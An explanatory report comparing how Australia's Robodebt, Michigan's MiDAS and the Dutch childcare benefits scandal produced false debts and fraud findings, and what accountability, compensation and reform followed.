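The EU's AI Act requires some of these records. Constantino points to its rules on technical documentation and record-keeping, and argues that the duty to provide human oversight must jointly bind the developer and the organisation using the system. Otherwise, each can claim that oversight was the other's job. Because the Act probably excludes programs that only follow fixed rules, an agency that uses a program like TEDS would need to put the same duties in its contracts. The contract should also require the supplier to fix its mistakes free of charge and to give the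 agency enough documentation and training to maintain the program without the supplier.

Public registers let people outside the agency see who is supposed to answer for a system's errors. Amsterdam and the British government already publish entries on some of their systems. A useful entry would name the system's owner and supplier, link to its audits, and list known faults with expected repair dates. Agencies may resist publishing faults because it is embarrassing and could help fraudsters. They could withhold the few details that would help someone cheat and publish the rest, since a claimant who has lost her benefit because of a known error has a strong interest in learning about it.

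Finally, independent auditors need to test the system itself and check later whether anything has changed. In the US, the federal government can pay 90% of the cost of building a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it. The National Health Law Program says that the approval process for continued funding relies heavily on assurances from states and contractors and does not fully test how the systems work. In 2020, state auditors in Colorado told the state to correct wrong dates in its Medicaid letters, and the state agreed, but in 2023 they found the same problem again. They also found that in two months the state had refused more than 16,000 people for not supplying information, and that 85% of them had received no letter in that period telling them what was missing. If part of the federal money depended on fixing such faults by a set date, both the state and its contractor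 would have a financial reason to act on the next audit.

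## What accountability followed in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. In Australia and Michigan, the software mostly followed simple rules, while the Dutch tax authority also used a model that learned from past cases. Courts, parliaments and commissions have since spent years working out who should explain the damage and who should pay for it.

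### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. Benefits there depend on what someone earns each fortnight, which an annual figure does not show. If someone did not supply old payslips, the department's program divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

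Suppose Ana lives in Australia and earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year. She then loses her job, spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. The program spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the program concludes that she should have received A$400 less in each fortnight on benefits:

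13 × 0.50 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

Ana owes nothing, but a 10% recovery fee, which the department charged many people, would add A$520 to her false debt. The longer someone was out of work, the more they appeared to owe. If Ana had earned the same A$26,000 in six fortnights and spent 20 on benefits, her average would still be A$1,000 a fortnight, but the false debt would be A$8,000. The method is accurate for people whose pay never changes, but they are less likely to need benefits for part of a year.

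Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payroll records. At its height, the automated scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week and left recipients to find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old. In Sweden's student welfare programme, by contrast, case officers explained discrepancies and gave students an immediate chance to correct wrong information, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023).

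### Warnings about the law

The government received legal warnings before the scheme began. In December 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated from averages might not comply with the law. An early briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, also indicated that the law would probably have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said that no new legislation was needed.

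In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. The department left the opinion in draft, and the scheme continued. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

Recipients exposed the problem from late 2016 by describing false debts to journalists and members of parliament, and volunteers collected their accounts through a campaign called #NotMyDebt. Tribunal members began ruling against the method in 2017, but their decisions helped only the people who had appealed. *The Automated Welfare State* accuses the government of having "gamed" merits review, and reports that review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

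Deanna Amato sued the government, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, after it took her tax refund to repay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no lawful basis. That left it little basis for defending hundreds of thousands of other debts calculated in the same way.

### What the Robodebt settlements paid for

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts, and paid another A$112 million, which also had to cover legal costs. Divided equally among the people who had paid, the extra money would come to less than A$300 each. The widely quoted figure of A$1.8 billion therefore consists mostly of debts people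 never owed, rather than compensation.

Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and wrote that its failure should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible ministers at different points. But he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, which made a claim for deliberate abuse of power hard to win.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then obtained documents and testimony that the court had not seen. The commission could not award compensation, but lawyers for the class used its evidence to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, about four times the first payment. Settling early got people their refunds sooner, but they had to bargain over compensation without knowing what officials had been told.

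### What happened to the people responsible

The Royal Commission, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, heard from witnesses including the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and criticised several ministers and senior officials by name. It found that Morrison had allowed a misleading proposal to reach Cabinet because he did not ask why the earlier advice about changing the law had disappeared.

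Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first declined to investigate, then reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how the commissioner, Paul Brereton, had handled a conflict of interest. NACC (2026) states that Brereton took no part in the investigation that followed, which used evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

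The NACC published its findings in March 2026, and two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, when the Ombudsman was investigating the scheme.

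The second finding helps explain why an earlier investigation did not stop Robodebt, since an ombudsman can judge an agency's conduct only if the agency answers truthfully.

The NACC did not refer either person to prosecutors. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not use key admissions made during the investigation. The public therefore got a better explanation but no trial, which may be a reasonable exchange, since officials who feared prosecution might have admitted much less.

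The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and the former departmental secretary Kathryn Campbell, as ACOSS (2026), the national body for Australia's welfare sector, noted. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed departmental failings for Morrison not realising the advice was misleading. Morrison's (2026) *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* presents the result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's main findings against him.

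The NACC rejected the allegation of corruption, but it looked only at particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and was not asked whether ministers had run the scheme competently. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Officials who mislead a minister are also responsible, even if the minister should have noticed.

A separate disciplinary process found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still in the service received penalties such as reprimands and fines. The process could not penalise people who had left, and most of the senior officials had left by then.

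### The recommendations on automated decisions

The Royal Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people when they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. A public body would monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted these recommendations in November 2023 and consulted on a framework in 2024.

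The NACC made no recommendations of its own because the relevant ones from the Royal Commission, on how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman, "have since been implemented". Progress on automated decisions has been slower. On the day the NACC reported, the independent MP Kate Chaney called for stronger regulation of them (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). In October 2026, more than three years after the Royal Commission reported, the Ombudsman found that the aged care assessment system did not comply with two of the Commission's recommendations on automation.

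### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Robodebt generated debt notices, but Michigan's system also generated findings of fraud. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) puts the system's cost at $52 million.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay. If the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If nobody replied within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at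 the case.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Mismatched records cannot prove that intention, and neither can a person's failure to answer a question they may never have seen. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly taking $2,000 could be billed $10,000 before interest. The state collected such debts from wages and tax refunds.

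Legal aid lawyers and law school clinics saw the same pattern in case after case. After claimants sued in federal court in 2015, the agency reviewed its earlier decisions. In a first batch of 22,427 findings made by the computer alone, 93% were wrong. The full review in 2017 gave these figures:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
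| Some involvement by an employee | 22,589 | 44% |

Having an employee involved was not much of a safeguard, since nearly 10,000 people in the second group still received a false finding of fraud. The table also doesn't prove that employees halved the error rate, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

The agency stopped issuing findings by computer alone at the end of August 2015, less than two years after it began. Compensation took much longer. The main state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, started in 2015 and went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court ruled that the time limit for suing ran from the date the state took someone's money. The state had argued that it ran from the earlier date of the notice, which would have defeated the case. In July 2022 the court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating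 their constitutional right to a fair procedure.

The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, who would get back more than the state had wrongly claimed from them. The settlement averages about $6,700 per person before legal fees.

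The state had falsely accused far more people. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people they could represent under the Supreme Court's limits. Someone whose money the state took too early, or who spent two years fighting the accusation but never paid, could get nothing from the settlement. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million by 2017, but a refund does not compensate for a bankruptcy or a job refused because of a fraud record.

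Michigan's legislature paid for the settlement with public funds, and the settlement required no official to pay anything. The agency's director moved to another post in January 2017. The state has since lowered its penalties for fraud and hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

In a later, separate case, the state agreed to a $55 million fund for workers whom it had ordered to repay benefits before resolving their protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). The case suggests that the agency had not stopped collecting first and checking afterwards. Requiring an employee to confirm each finding of fraud does not protect people when the agency collects repayments.

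### Law, selection and official conduct in the Dutch affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later compares the payments with their actual income and costs. For more than a decade, it wrongly accused many parents of fraud or demanded enormous repayments for small mistakes. The law and the way officials applied it caused much of the harm, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal.

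The authority and the courts interpreted the law so harshly that even an error-free computer system would have produced the same ruinous bills. For example, parents might have to pay €2,000 of a €12,000 annual childcare bill, with the benefit covering the other €10,000. If they paid only €1,500, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. A proportionate rule would let them keep the benefit for the share of the costs they could prove, about 96%, and repay €417. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

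From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for risk and select which ones to scrutinise. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An employee checked the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the employee got no information about why the model had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Because one part of the state was in effect paying another, the fine was more useful as a public judgement than as a punishment.

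Official conduct turned suspicion into debt. A fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients as a group, before anybody had assessed the individual families. The government now looks for five signs of this bias when it decides who was a victim, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter from the state secretary in charge of compensation:

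- officials stopped the benefit without an individual assessment
- they demanded too wide a range of documents
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

None of these requires software. Officials also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan.

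Some people inside the authority objected. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the same investigation that August, but most parents had to wait until persistent work by a lawyer, two MPs and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws made the affair too prominent to ignore. Palmen is now a state secretary and signs the letters about compensation.

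In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed the law and the judges who had upheld it. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, but his party won the election in March 2021 and he remained prime minister. The finance ministry had reported its own tax service for possible extortion and discrimination, but prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to bring charges.

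### Where Dutch compensation stands

The Dutch state has been much more generous than Australia or Michigan. Recognised victims get at least €30,000. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of the state secretary's written answers to MPs, reports 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025, who had received an average of about €40,400 from the main assessment. The whole operation, including help with debts and other support, had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government expects it to cost up to €11.6 billion.

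But deciding who qualifies has been slow and often wrong. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. Judges set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%). The agency had to pay a penalty for missing a deadline, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Higher penalties do not help an agency decide faster if it lacks the staff or a workable procedure.

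The main assessments are now almost complete, and the backlog consists largely of claims for further losses, such as a lost home or business. More than 20,000 parents had filed such a claim by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000. It has moved parents away from an expert committee that would have needed another 10 to 20 years to hear all the claims.

The other routes also have problems. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH, a foundation that handles many of the claims, was finishing about 300 a month but needed to finish at least 675. It had about 7,250 claims in July, which would take about two years at the current rate. In October Palmen told parliament again that the target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was under pressure (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling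 bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

The route a parent takes can also affect how much compensation they receive. SGH paid an average of €72,937, while the expert committee paid €26,000, according to government answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette. The government attributed the difference to the kinds of cases each route receives and to their different approaches to proving what caused a loss. The difference in cases may be harmless, but the different approaches to proof mean that two families with the same losses could get different amounts from a scheme meant to repair unequal treatment.

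The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Some had qualified because the tax authority could not show that it had written to them before cancelling their benefit, but mailing records later turned up. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how a parent replied. She has refused to reopen the assessments because that would cause great distress and delay.

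This choice is defensible. The authority kept the records, so it is fair that parents do not bear the consequences when it fails to find them. The choice is also expensive, and the government cannot say how many payments depended on it.

The scheme does not cover all the harm. Authorities took children of some affected parents into care, and the government had promised to re-examine those cases. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Three MPs have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026),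 and other children may now sue.

### How the outcomes compare

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in stopping the practice | Almost five years after the first legal advice | Just under two years after it began | More than two and a half years after the internal memo |
| Delay in paying | Refunds from 2020, further settlement in 2025 | Main settlement paid in 2024 | Flat payments from 2021, further claims still open |
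| Money beyond refunds | A$112 million, then A$475 million | Part of a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| Personal consequences | Two officials found corrupt, 12 current and former officials found in breach of the code of conduct, no prosecutions | Director moved to another post | Government resigned, no prosecutions |
| Changes to the system | No debts from averages alone; wider rules on automation incomplete | Employee takes part in findings of fraud; lower penalties | Proportionate repayment and a hardship clause |

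Australia refunded people fastest once it had conceded that its method was unlawful, because it could identify the debts from its own records without asking each person what had happened. The Dutch state also tried to compensate each family for wider harm, which required evidence about lost homes, broken relationships and damaged careers, and the work overwhelmed it. Both remedies are necessary, but an agency can refund the money before it assesses the wider harm. Michigan neither refunded nor compensated well the people the court's time limit excluded.

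The consequences for individuals had little to do with the number of victims. Politicians could lose office, but voters could return them, as Dutch voters did with Rutte. Officials were harder to hold accountable because it took years to establish what they had known, and by then many had left. The strongest findings against individuals, those against Withnell and Wilson, concern misleading other public bodies. Nobody has been punished simply for running an unlawful system. This is consistent with how widely responsibility was shared, but it gives future managers little reason to stop such a system.

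### Repairing 17 years of miscalculated income

Services Australia soon had to deal with another old error. From about 2003 to December 2020, it unlawfully divided people's wages between benefit fortnights, a practice called income apportionment. The practice arose because employers' pay periods often did not match the agency's fortnights. If a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, staff and software split the pay by the number of days in each, without evidence of when the person had earned it.

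Suppose Ana's payslip covers two weeks and shows A$700, all of which she earned in the first week. One benefit fortnight ends after that week and the next begins. The agency counts A$350 in each. Under the rules of the Robodebt example, the effect depends on when she was on benefits:

- If she claimed only from the second fortnight, when she earned nothing, the agency pays her A$75 too little.
- If she was on benefits in both, it should have deducted A$250 in the first and nothing in the second. It deducts A$75 in each, and so pays her A$100 too much.

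The sums are much smaller than most robodebts. The errors favoured some people and disadvantaged others, so the agency could not simply refund everyone. Recalculating each case correctly would require daily work records that many employers no longer have. These difficulties make a slow repair easier to understand, but they don't excuse the lack of a plan.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a statement in August 2023 on whether the practice was lawful, then investigated how Services Australia and the Department of Social Services were dealing with the consequences. According to Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site that carried the announcement, the second investigation found that the agencies should have made more progress, given how long they had known about the problem and how many people it might affect. It also found that they lacked a comprehensive plan to remedy the problem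 and could have explained the error more clearly to the public and their own staff.

Both agencies accepted all eight recommendations. The Ombudsman also said that any agency that finds a systemic error should promptly measure the scale, consider every option for a fair remedy, give staff good guidance, tell people what went wrong and why the repair is taking time, and report complaints about the repair to its executives. Under Robodebt, the department would have failed the first step because it did not look beyond the people who complained.

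What the agencies owed people remained unsettled after they accepted the recommendations. The August 2024 tribunal ruling, which the department answered with its own reading of the law, concerned this same method. In late 2025 Parliament ended much of the uncertainty by retrospectively validating the old calculations. It also created a scheme for affected people to apply for a payment of up to A$600.

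The payment could exceed what someone in Ana's position lost, and a flat scheme avoids the case-by-case inquiry that has delayed Dutch compensation. But people have to apply, even though the agency's records show who had a debt. After the Dutch courts changed their reading of the law, the state had to pay for the consequences. Australia instead changed the law to make the agency's reading correct, so claimants were left with a modest payment and could no longer argue that their debts had been unlawful.
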